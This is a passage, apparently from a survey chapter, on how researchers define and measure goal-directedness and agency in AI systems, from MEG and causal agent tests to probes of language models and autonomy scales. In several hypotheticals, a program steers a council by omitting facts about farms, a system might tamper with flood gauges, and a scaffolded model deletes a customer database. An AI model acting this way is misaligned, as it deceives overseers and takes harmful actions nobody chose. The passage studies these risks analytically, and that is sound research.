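| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon (36 would do) | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

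These results mostly match what a person would conclude. The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as the behavior of an agent because the balloon was hard to reach and few simple rules would have led there. To handle the change of balloon, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent model in which goals occasionally change. With fixed goals, the agent score was 92.1, and the device description would have scored better.

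The formula divides all the probability between two descriptions, even when neither is any good, so the 92% for the random walk does not mean that a device rule explains it. Guessing all four moves equally would score 138.6, which beats both descriptions. The calculation also did not test whether the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, as people might say it does, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. Orseau and colleagues think that behavior stops looking purposeful once one sees the simple rule behind it, and they are probably right about the wall-follower's path.

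To avoid hand-made lists, Orseau and colleagues suggest considering every computable device and giving less weight to those with longer descriptions. This brings back a version of the original problem. A device can contain a general planning program together with a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner. Past a certain point, further purposeful behaviour cannot make the agent description any more probable. If the observer also gives less weight to devices that need more computing time, the limit is much weaker, but the agent description is still not penalised for the computation its planning requires, and everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose to compensate by, for instance, doubling the penalty on the length of a goal. This correction is ad hoc, and a different one would move the line between agents and devices.

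### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how goal-directed a system is, without deciding whether it is an agent. They drop the competing device description and ask how much better they can predict the system's actions from a goal than by chance. In their running example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at the left or right end. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. Getting the cheese has utility +1 and missing it has utility −1.

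Predicting the mouse's behaviour from this goal requires some assumption about how well it pursues the goal. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that the mouse could have. For each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its success rate. (Randomness here is entropy, hence "maximum entropy goal-directedness", or MEG.) For a single decision, the resulting predictions are

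p(action) = e^(β × expected utility of the action) / the sum of the same expression over all actions

The number β stands for how reliably the system serves the goal. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. If there are n possible actions,

MEG = the largest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

where the average is over what the system really does. With several decisions, the terms add up.

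For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2. The average of ln p is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. The MEG would be 0.69 if the mouse always went towards the cheese, and only 0.02 if it did so 60% of the time. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also gets 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident either, and note that anyone who dislikes it can add a minus sign.

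They prove that the measure has three properties one would want:

- Multiplying a utility function by a number other than zero, or adding a constant, makes no difference. With β simply fixed at 1, the mouse that always goes for the cheese would look more goal-directed if the cheese were worth 2 instead of 1.
- MEG is zero for a system that acts at random and reaches its maximum when the system always takes the only best action. The maximum is higher when there are more decisions or more options, since there is more opportunity to see evidence of a goal.
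- A system cannot be goal-directed towards something that it has no way to affect.

MEG can also distinguish the two flood programs, which could not be told apart by the last line of their code. Suppose half of all councils approve the wide channel only if the report leaves out the farms, and the other half distrust short reports and approve it only if the report mentions the farms. Both programs have information about which sort of council they are writing for. The program that ranks reports by their effect leaves out or mentions the farms accordingly, so the council always builds the wide channel. Its MEG towards "the wide channel gets built" is 0.69, the maximum. The program that compares channels as engineering projects always mentions the farms. It gets the channel built half the time, as random reports would, so its MEG is 0. MEG identifies the program that steers the council only if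 someone considers the council's decision as a possible target and tests both sorts of council.

When the goal isn't known in advance, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, for example when a system that recommends content may be influencing its users' preferences in some unknown way. For a system that follows instructions, the utility function has to depend on the user's instruction, because otherwise obeying two opposite requests looks like having no goal. They also prove that if a system's actions affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, the system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An evaluator who suspects a distant goal can therefore look for signs of it sooner.

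MacDermott and colleagues ran small experiments in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid in which wind sometimes blows the system towards a cliff as it makes its way to a goal. As they made its moves more random, MEG towards the best-fitting utility function fell from 26.1 to about 0.1. In another experiment, they kept the behaviour optimal but made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. MEG towards the actual reward dropped from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. But MEG towards the best-fitting function hardly changed (34.3 before, 35.4 after). The system always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal covering only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the reward it was actually maximising. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm may find only a lower bound, as happened with the one-square goal, where the best-fitting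 function it found scored below the true reward.

MEG has no device description, so it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour but not whether a mechanical rule would predict it just as well. A thermostat that always switches correctly gets the maximum MEG towards room temperature, and the perfect mouse also gets the maximum. The formulas of Orseau and colleagues give a less clear-cut result for the mouse. For ten trials, five with the cheese on each side, with a single goal and device rules that react only to the side, M_g is 1/11, M_d is 1/36, and P(agent) is only 0.77, because "go to the side where the cheese is" is a simple rule as well as a goal.

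MacDermott and colleagues name other limits. The calculation requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, which may be impractical, and the calculation may be intractable for large problems. The result also depends heavily on the chosen variables. For example, almost any fixed behaviour is fully goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. The score holds only for the situations tested, and two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. A low score therefore means that evidence for a goal is lacking, not that the system has no goal.

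### Tests on language models

A system that performs badly may be incapable, or it may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full use of its abilities − random performance)

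Suppose the task is to stack the two tallest of five blocks, and that random pairs average 15 cm. One model measures well enough to reach 17.4 cm on average but only reaches 16.8 cm, so its GD is 1.8/2.4 = 0.75. Another measures badly, could reach 16.5 cm at best, and does so. Its GD is 1, even though its towers are lower. (The figures are invented.)

The denominator is difficult to estimate, so Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and tested those separately. A model could measure a block any number of times, with random errors of about 10%. They recorded the model's errors when its only task was to estimate a block's height, then simulated the towers it would build with estimates that accurate. Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the model also had to build the towers one move at a time, while the environment replaced a fifth of its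 moves with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, on tasks with at most five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness (a GD of 1), especially where they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Long conversations did not explain the drop. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but it did no better than other models when it had to plan and build together, so its GD was low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. On the measuring task, Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better when the prompt told it to "really go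 for it" and worse when the prompt said the answer didn't matter.

The ranking of models was similar across tasks, and mostly held in another test in which a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. This makes it more plausible that GD reflects something about the model and not only the task. However, the method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the short subtasks. If it does not, GD comes out too high. Everitt and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses. Much more capable models have since appeared, so the scores are more useful for assessing the method than for assessing current systems.

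GD has a more basic drawback as a way to distinguish tools from agents. It measures how fully a system uses its abilities for the goal the user has given it, which is what one wants from a tool. Karnofsky's planner would score 1. Everitt and colleagues worry that a system can be too goal-directed, since many ethical principles forbid some means to a permitted end, and a system that used every available means would break them. They measured only goals set in the prompt, though they acknowledge that a model may also have goals from its training, such as keeping answers short, that compete with the block task. GD does not measure goals the user never gave, which are the ones that would make a supposed tool behave like an agent.

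#### Looking inside the model

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) look for signs of goals inside models. They compare how likely a behaviour is when a reward is picked at random and optimised with how likely it is when the behaviour itself is picked at random. A high ratio of the first to the second suggests that the behaviour serves some reward. They trained a classifier to estimate this ratio in artificial environments with ten states and four actions. The best single predictor was whether the behaviour stayed in the same state, and behaviour that kept many options open scored higher.

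Xu and Rivera then tried something similar on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies on mathematics problems, some with feedback on every word-piece of the text and some with feedback on only one or ten. A classifier that read the models' internal activity could tell these copies apart, even on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera treat sparse feedback as the counterpart of a reward that arrives only at the end of a long effort. The analogy is loose, because the classifier detected how often a model had received feedback, and a model does not acquire a goal just because its feedback was rare.

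Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its moves became less accurate in larger and denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the door was removed and the key left in place, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, something learned in training was competing with the goal in the prompt, and GD would record this only as a failure to use ability.

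They also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. The best probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. This allowed a fairer test, since a move that is bad in the real maze can be good on the model's map. On average, 58% of the mistaken moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, which supports the idea that many mistakes came from a poor map rather than from not pursuing the goal. But some of the agreement must be luck, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal. Overall, the real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map (about 87% against 82.5%).

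Another probe predicted the model's coming moves directly from its internal activity. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time. Before the reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. So the model's activity contains some information about a plan. It is less clear whether the model uses the information that the probes find. Arghal and colleagues replaced internal activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the model was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when the replacement was made in all layers at once and at particular places in the text. Editing single layers at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect.

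### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and a good fit does not establish that the system has a goal. They support this with problem cases, which weaken some measures more than others.

Some cases involve goals that the system cannot affect. A mouse looks for cheese in a grid that contains none, a stone "craves" cheese but cannot move, and a mouse "collects" a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that random behaviour is then as good as optimal behaviour, so anything might count as pursuing the goal. They concede that the proof about causal influence may deal with the stone, but think that the answer for the black hole depends on how one sets up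 the model. MEG seems to handle all three cases correctly. If every action leads to the same utility, knowing the goal does not help predict behaviour better than chance for any value of β, so MEG is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that all behaviours then tie for the highest possible score in the case of the missing cheese, which is true, but that score is zero, as it should be.

Orseau and colleagues' formula also handles this case. If a mouse in a grid without cheese runs ten steps in one direction in a single context, all four moves are equally optimal at every step, and M_g is (1/4)¹⁰ × 1/11. The odds are then about 40,000 to 1 that the mouse is a device with respect to cheese. GD is undefined in such cases because it becomes 0/0.

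Their objection about precision is harder to answer. A mouse going after cheese might want this piece, any cheese, cheese now, or just to stop being hungry. Two goals that lead to the same actions in every test get the same score, however long the tests go on. This problem has already appeared in CliffWorld, where a narrower goal than the true one fitted the behaviour better. It is serious for safety. The goals "keep the streets dry" and "keep the flood gauges reading low" lead to the same actions until somebody gives the system control of the gauges. Evaluators should create situations in which suspected goals conflict, but they can do this only for goals that somebody has thought of. The behavioural measures can therefore all show that a system is pursuing a goal within a certain range, but none can identify the exact goal.

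If two mice want the same cheese and each one's best move depends on what the other does, the causal diagram behind MEG contains a loop and the calculation fails. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An evaluator can avoid this by holding one mouse's behaviour fixed and treating it as part of the environment. The other mouse's score then applies only against that fixed behaviour, which is a limitation for any system that deals with people or other AI systems.

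Methods that look inside the model have a different problem, because systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. This is good evidence against a universal goal detector that reads raw weights, but weaker evidence against the methods of Xu and Rivera or Arghal and colleagues, who read the activity of one particular model as it processed text and found usable information. Their probes might well fail on a different model. Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow is in effect looking for cheese, but a perfect map of its brain would show only that it seeks yellow things. A probe would need facts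 about the mouse's surroundings to identify cheese as the goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how systems behave over time in realistic simulations with other agents, without trying to define the systems' goals. This would help with the two mice, and it fits research on real mice in which brain activity tracked progress through a task rather than a particular goal. But someone still has to decide which behaviour in the simulation counts as persistence. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge the objection that a simulation could soon be out of date because the way people use AI keeps changing.

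Their main conclusion, that goal-directedness is relative to an observer's model, is no objection to Orseau and colleagues, who call their own definition relative and their probabilities subjective. It doesn't make the results arbitrary either, because once someone has fixed the goals, variables and alternatives, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same number, which can be unwelcome to the person who made those choices. The criticism applies most strongly to Everitt and colleagues' suggestion that goal-directedness is an intrinsic property of a model, because their evidence is similar rankings in a single world of blocks. They acknowledge that establishing it would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

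Showing that a system is only a tool is harder than showing that it pursues a particular goal. Tests on enough different councils could show that the flood program's reports do not depend on how the council will react, but they could not show that the program has no goal at all.

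## Where the system begins and ends

Every test so far starts after somebody has decided what the system is. With a mouse or a chess computer, that decision is so easy that it goes unnoticed. It is harder with a language model, because people can put the same weights (the numbers that training has set) to work in very different surroundings. Suppose a company's website is down because its server's disk is full, and one file of weights can take part in the repair in any of four ways:

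1. As a next-word predictor, it takes the server's log as text and gives a probability to every word that could come next.
2. As a chat assistant, it runs inside software that picks words by those probabilities, so an employee who describes the problem gets a reply advising her to delete old files.
3. In a loop with a command line, a scaffold runs each command the model writes, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again until the website is back.
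4. With an obedient user, the employee does the scaffold's job. She copies each command into the command line and pastes back the result without reading either.

(The file here holds the weights after the further training that developers usually do before offering a model as an assistant.) The loop and the obedient employee send the server the same commands in the same order. Yet anyone who looks only at the model would say that it executes nothing when the employee copies the commands.

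### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a definition based on experiments. An agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

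Their small example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it goes right. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The mouse would also switch to left if the cheese's original odds stayed the same but the ice made the mouse slip 75% of the time, because choosing left would then usually take it right.

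In another experiment, whether the mouse gets the cheese no longer depends on where it ends up. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting the cheese.

A thermostat set to 20 °C fails the test because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. At 18 °C, it would turn the heater on and leave it on as the room got colder. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have made the thermostat switch the other way, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues accept both conclusions. In reinforcement learning, they likewise consider the training process an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because nothing changes that policy after training ends. In their view, much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that created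 them.

Leaving out that process can hide a problem. Some researchers proposed that a recommendation system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such a model from past clicks, which already reflect how people changed after seeing recommendations. If people had changed differently, the predictions would differ, and so would the recommendations. By the causal test, the system is therefore influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, although a diagram of the running system alone would not show it.

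The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this with an example whose variables are a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. An observer who includes all three finds that the blueprint is a decision and that correct readings are its goal, since the designer would draw a different blueprint for a different temperature scale. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the observer leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is the thermometer. All three descriptions accurately describe the designer's work, but someone who had only the one without the blueprint could easily mistake the thermometer for an agent.

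### One model, four systems

To apply the causal test to the language model, suppose that the server's delete command now moves files to a bin on the same disk, which frees no space. For a capable model, one would expect these verdicts:

| | Does it execute its output? | Does the goal of a working website predict its behaviour? | Does it adapt to the changed command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word predictor | No | Only if the text is by someone with that goal | Only if the text mentions the change |
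| Chat assistant | No | Yes, if the user asks for that | Only if the user mentions the change |
| Loop with a command line | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it reads that the disk is still full |
| Model and obedient employee | The pair does | Yes, for the pair | Yes, for the pair |

The weights are the same in every row. The loop adapts because the scaffold adds each result to the text that determines the model's next command. Whether this counts as a change of policy depends on what "policy" refers to. The rule that turns text into probabilities never changes, so by the reasoning that Kenton and colleagues apply to a trained policy, even the loop would not meet their definition of an agent. However, what the model does about this particular server does change. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) start from the same definition and credit language models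 with a form of adaptation, because they adjust their responses to the conversation without any change to their internal parameters. Counting this as adaptation seems more useful for safety, since the model's commands affect the server whether or not the weights change.

The predictor's row is further complicated because human text records what people did to get what they wanted, and a good predictor has to reproduce that behaviour. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, summarises two accounts of this. According to Andreas, a language model trained on human text learns to model the agents who produced it, and a prompt selects one of them. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model in conversation as playing a role, and attribute much of its apparent goal-directed behaviour to that role.

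If the server's log comes from a careful administrator, for example, the likely next command lists the largest files before deleting any. If it comes from an intruder, the likely next command may wipe the disk. In both cases the model is predicting text, and the goals belong to the people it imitates. Someone who tests it only on administrators' logs will find it strongly directed towards keeping the website working, but will not find this if they include intruders' logs. If a scaffold runs the model's output, though, the intruder's command wipes a real disk whether or not the model has a goal.

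Further training may make the Assistant more than one character among many. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) notes that this training typically adjusts only the Assistant's outputs. In its experiments, trained models became better at distinguishing text they were producing as the Assistant from text they were only reading. Their predictions also narrowed to fewer possible words, mainly in the Assistant's role, and more so when they read their own earlier output. So the difference between predicting and assisting is partly in the weights, not only in how an observer describes the system. These results do not establish that the Assistant has goals of its own.

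### When two parts make one agent

The employee and the model can form an agent even if neither is trying to fix the website. Suppose a model learns to predict how likely each command is to fix the website, and its training rewards only accuracy. The employee runs whichever command has the highest prediction. Deleting logs works 80% of the time and restarting the server 30%, so she deletes logs. Then the server changes, and deleting logs works only 10% of the time. After more training, the model predicts 10% for deleting logs and 30% for restarting the server, so she restarts the server. The pair has switched to the command that is now more likely to fix the website.

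Actor-critic is a standard reinforcement learning design of this kind. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Kenton and colleagues describe the system as two agents: the critic, whose goal is a small prediction error, and the actor, whose goal is a high prediction. When they model the same system with fewer variables, it is a single agent that pursues the reward. They warn that a diagram showing only the critic as an agent would lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that the system is not trying to influence the reward.

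They did not explain what makes the single-agent description legitimate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, require the simple description to faithfully capture the causal relationships in the detailed one. They treat a group as one agent when doing so predicts what the group does. They also require behaviour that changes with circumstances, which excludes trivial agents whose utility function gives every outcome the same score.

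This makes the boundary around the model and the employee testable. Suppose the model prints a command that would free space by deleting the customer database. If the employee runs it, treating the pair as one agent that follows the model's plan correctly predicts what happens. If she refuses, that prediction is wrong, and an accurate description must treat her as a separate decision-maker. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can miss this distinction because it merges a human and a robot into one agent whenever they share the same utility function, which they regard as an error to correct in later work. The error would be serious in a review of human approval, because the reviewer needs to know whether the employee decides independently.

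### The argument that agency depends on a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system has agency always depends on an observer's choices. It uses a four-part definition of agency, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argues that applying each part requires a prior choice.

The first part is individuality, meaning that an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick in a person's hand could count as part of the person or part of the environment. They also mention a learning system built on a neural network, whose boundary could include the whole network and its random number generator or only the last few layers. The choice of boundary matters for the server because a language model produces probabilities, and a random number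 generator then picks the word. If the generator is outside the boundary, the model never issues a command.

The choice of which side to call the agent can itself be a matter of labelling. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) formally defines an agent as something that receives observations and produces actions, and an environment as something that receives actions and produces observations. Because swapping the labels turns every agent into an environment, either the employee or the model can be called the agent, with the other as its environment.

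An agent must also be the source of its own action. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' point that whether something counts as the source depends on the choice of variables. The repair begins with the employee if the variables include her request, but with the model if they start at the first command.

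Normativity means that the system has goals or standards that regulate what it does. Every behaviour fits some goal, as with the twitching creature, so an observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. Each measure based on the intentional stance includes such a principle, for example a preference for short descriptions.

The last part is adaptivity, which requires the system to adjust its behaviour in pursuit of its goals. A rule that gives different outputs for different inputs looks adaptive if any change in output counts, but fixed if the rule itself has to change, because the same input always leads to the same output. The frozen weights in the loop are an example.

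Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on a reference frame, the set of these four choices, because each condition for agency depends on one of them. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and offer neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

The four premises do not support the conclusion equally well. Choosing a boundary seems mostly to settle which system one is asking about, and a model and a model with a command line unsurprisingly get different answers. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the other three conditions would still depend on a frame. But for the source of action, they claim only that two choices of variables give opposite verdicts in some cases, which does not show that the verdict could change for every system. It is hard to find a sensible frame in which a person planning a journey is not an agent, or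 in which a loose stone is one. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, but having to choose does not make every choice equally good, and they themselves suggest that a frame's power to predict or explain could be a reason to prefer it.

### Looking for agency inside the system

In a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They also distrust definitions based on behaviour, because the best poker player may lose through bad luck and a system may behave like an agent for quite different internal reasons. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) similarly criticises models built from the outside, including Kenton and colleagues', and looks for a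 mechanism within the system that initiates its actions.

Kagan and colleagues propose to sort systems by how they turn an input I into a response R:

- Class I: R = α × I + noise, where α may drift over time but never depends on the input. The system has no memory.
- Class II: R = T(I) + noise, where T is a fixed transformation that can make use of stored information about past inputs.
- Class III: R = T(I) + noise, and after each response T itself changes, by a rule T_next = G(T, R).

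Only Class III systems can be agents, but being in Class III does not by itself make a system an agent.

They simulated one system from each class and fed all three a smoothly alternating signal. When they plotted output against input, a thermostatic switch stayed on two fixed lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage it has already received, traced the same loop repeatedly. A memristor with added mechanisms that adjusted its sensitivity to its own recent activity traced a loop that gradually moved. The plots are enough to tell the three simulated devices apart without attributing a goal to any of them.

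However, the classes are less objective than they look. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but a bang-bang controller is one that switches between fully on and fully off, which is also what an on/off thermostat does. Their simulation doesn't show which class a real thermostat belongs in, because its thermostatic switch alternates on a timer regardless of its input.

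A deeper problem is that the line between Class II and Class III depends on what an observer counts as part of the state and what as part of the transformation, although the test was supposed to remove the observer's choice. Kagan and colleagues keep the ordinary memristor in Class II because fixed equations govern its changing internal state. Fixed equations also govern the sensitivity of the adaptive memristor, so an observer could count that sensitivity as part of its state, which would move the device to Class II. The language model is ambiguous in the same way. On its own, it applies a fixed transformation, which is Class II at most. In the loop, its earlier commands are in the text and alter how it responds to the next result. The loop is still in Class II and cannot be an agent if the text counts as part of the state, but it is in Class III and might be one if the text counts as part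 of the transformation.

### The view that no AI system has agency

One can also deny agency to all four systems because people set their purposes. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, alternatives, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. In his view, current AI systems receive their intentions from outside and behave deterministically, apart from randomness that developers build in. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its manufacturer modifies it, as one would a tool. Calling it an agent diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use it.

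*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a witness with a courtroom recording. Both may produce the same words, but only the witness is bound by the standards of honest testimony. The paper argues that AI systems only imitate a commitment to such standards, and that the imitation fails in unfamiliar situations, under hostile pressure and when objectives conflict.

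Rehak is right that if the loop wipes the customer database, the responsibility lies with the company that connected it to the server, not with the model. But the loop still behaves differently from a hammer. Rehak himself says that systems described as autonomous pursue given tasks dynamically once people have set the goals and rules. Miehling and colleagues call this autonomy in means, as opposed to autonomy in choosing ends, and it is enough to create the danger that Karnofsky and his critics were discussing. If the model finds that deleting the database would free space and the scaffold runs the command, the database is deleted without anyone at the company having chosen that.

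Two of Rehak's factual claims also look too strong. He writes that AI systems have no internal representation, but Arghal and colleagues' probes recovered a rough map of the maze from their model. That model also sometimes fetched a useless key, so people do not deliberately set everything a model pursues, even if they cause it through training. The comparison with a recording is also weak, because a recording plays the same words whatever happens in the courtroom, while the loop changes its commands when the old ones stop working. None of this shows that a model makes conscious decisions or is bound by standards, so anyone who requires those for agency can still say that all four systems lack it.

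### Stating the frame

A distinction can be objective even if it depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Likewise, once an observer has fixed the boundary, the variables and what counts as adapting, it is a matter of fact whether the loop changes its commands when deleting files stops freeing space.

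The comparison with speed is limited because physics has an exact rule for converting one speed into the other, while no general rule converts a judgment about the weights into a judgment about the loop. Jørgensen and colleagues' condition partly fills this gap by testing whether a simpler description of a system is faithful to a more detailed one. Until a more general rule exists, it seems sensible to follow *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), which specifies the observer's choices as part of its definition of an agent and compares systems only when those choices match.

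Some boundaries, unlike frames of reference in physics, are clearly better than others for a particular decision. A company deciding whether to connect a model to its server should judge the model together with its scaffold and permissions. If the company relies on an employee to approve each command, the boundary has to include her, and the company needs to find out how often she refuses harmful commands. A developer about to publish a model's weights has to consider the loops that other people could build around the model.

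## Degrees of agency instead of a line

Even after a company has drawn a boundary around its model, scaffold and staff, the system inside it may be neither clearly a tool nor clearly an agent. Many researchers have therefore stopped asking whether a system is an agent and ask how much agency it has. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoided a yes-or-no definition and named four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

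- Underspecification is how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness is how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

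Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, pick the papers, read them and write the notes, while a more agentic system can do all of this given only the topic. On this account, changing Karnofsky's last line from "report" to "execute" mainly increases the directness of impact, so it is only one of several ways to make a system more agentic.

In the same year, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* described agentic systems as those that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. The paper used the word "agenticness", which other researchers have adopted as the name for a property that comes in degrees.

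### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use a single scale. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement, and they name each level after what remains for the user to do:

1. **Operator.** The user plans the work, and the agent helps when called on. It may suggest an action but does not carry it out until the user approves.
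2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent both plan and carry out tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out most tasks, and asks the user for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to take a consequential action.
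5. **Observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other means of control.

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at five levels of autonomy, using the same model, tools and computer to work on a report about the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, it may ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it chooses a format and asks only for confirmation. A very capable agent can therefore operate at a low level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only use a calculator, but runs all day unsupervised, has low agency and high autonomy.

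The scale combines who plans the work with who approves it, and these can vary separately. Level 1 requires the user to call on the agent or approve its actions, while level 4 requires approval only for consequential actions. A coding agent that plans a whole project alone but asks before every command plans like a level 4 agent and has the controls of a level 1 agent. Feng and colleagues use "user" for whoever makes the initial request, so the user can be another AI. A level 4 agent may therefore get all its approvals from another AI, and a regulator who wants human approval has to require it separately.

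Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent will operate. Testers would first give the agent tasks with no help, then allow approvals, then consultation, and so on until its success rate reaches a threshold T. As an invented example, suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with consultation. It is at level 5 if T is 65%, level 4 if T is 80%, and level 3 if T is 90%. The test measures how much help the agent needs to succeed rather than how much involvement its developers designed in. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone would therefore get a low level, though its incompetence hardly makes it safer.

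### Profiles with four dimensions

A single scale leaves out what the agent can affect and how many things it can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of agents from computer science and drew four dimensions from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each runs from 0 to 5. Three of the scales, slightly shortened, are as follows:

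| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No task |
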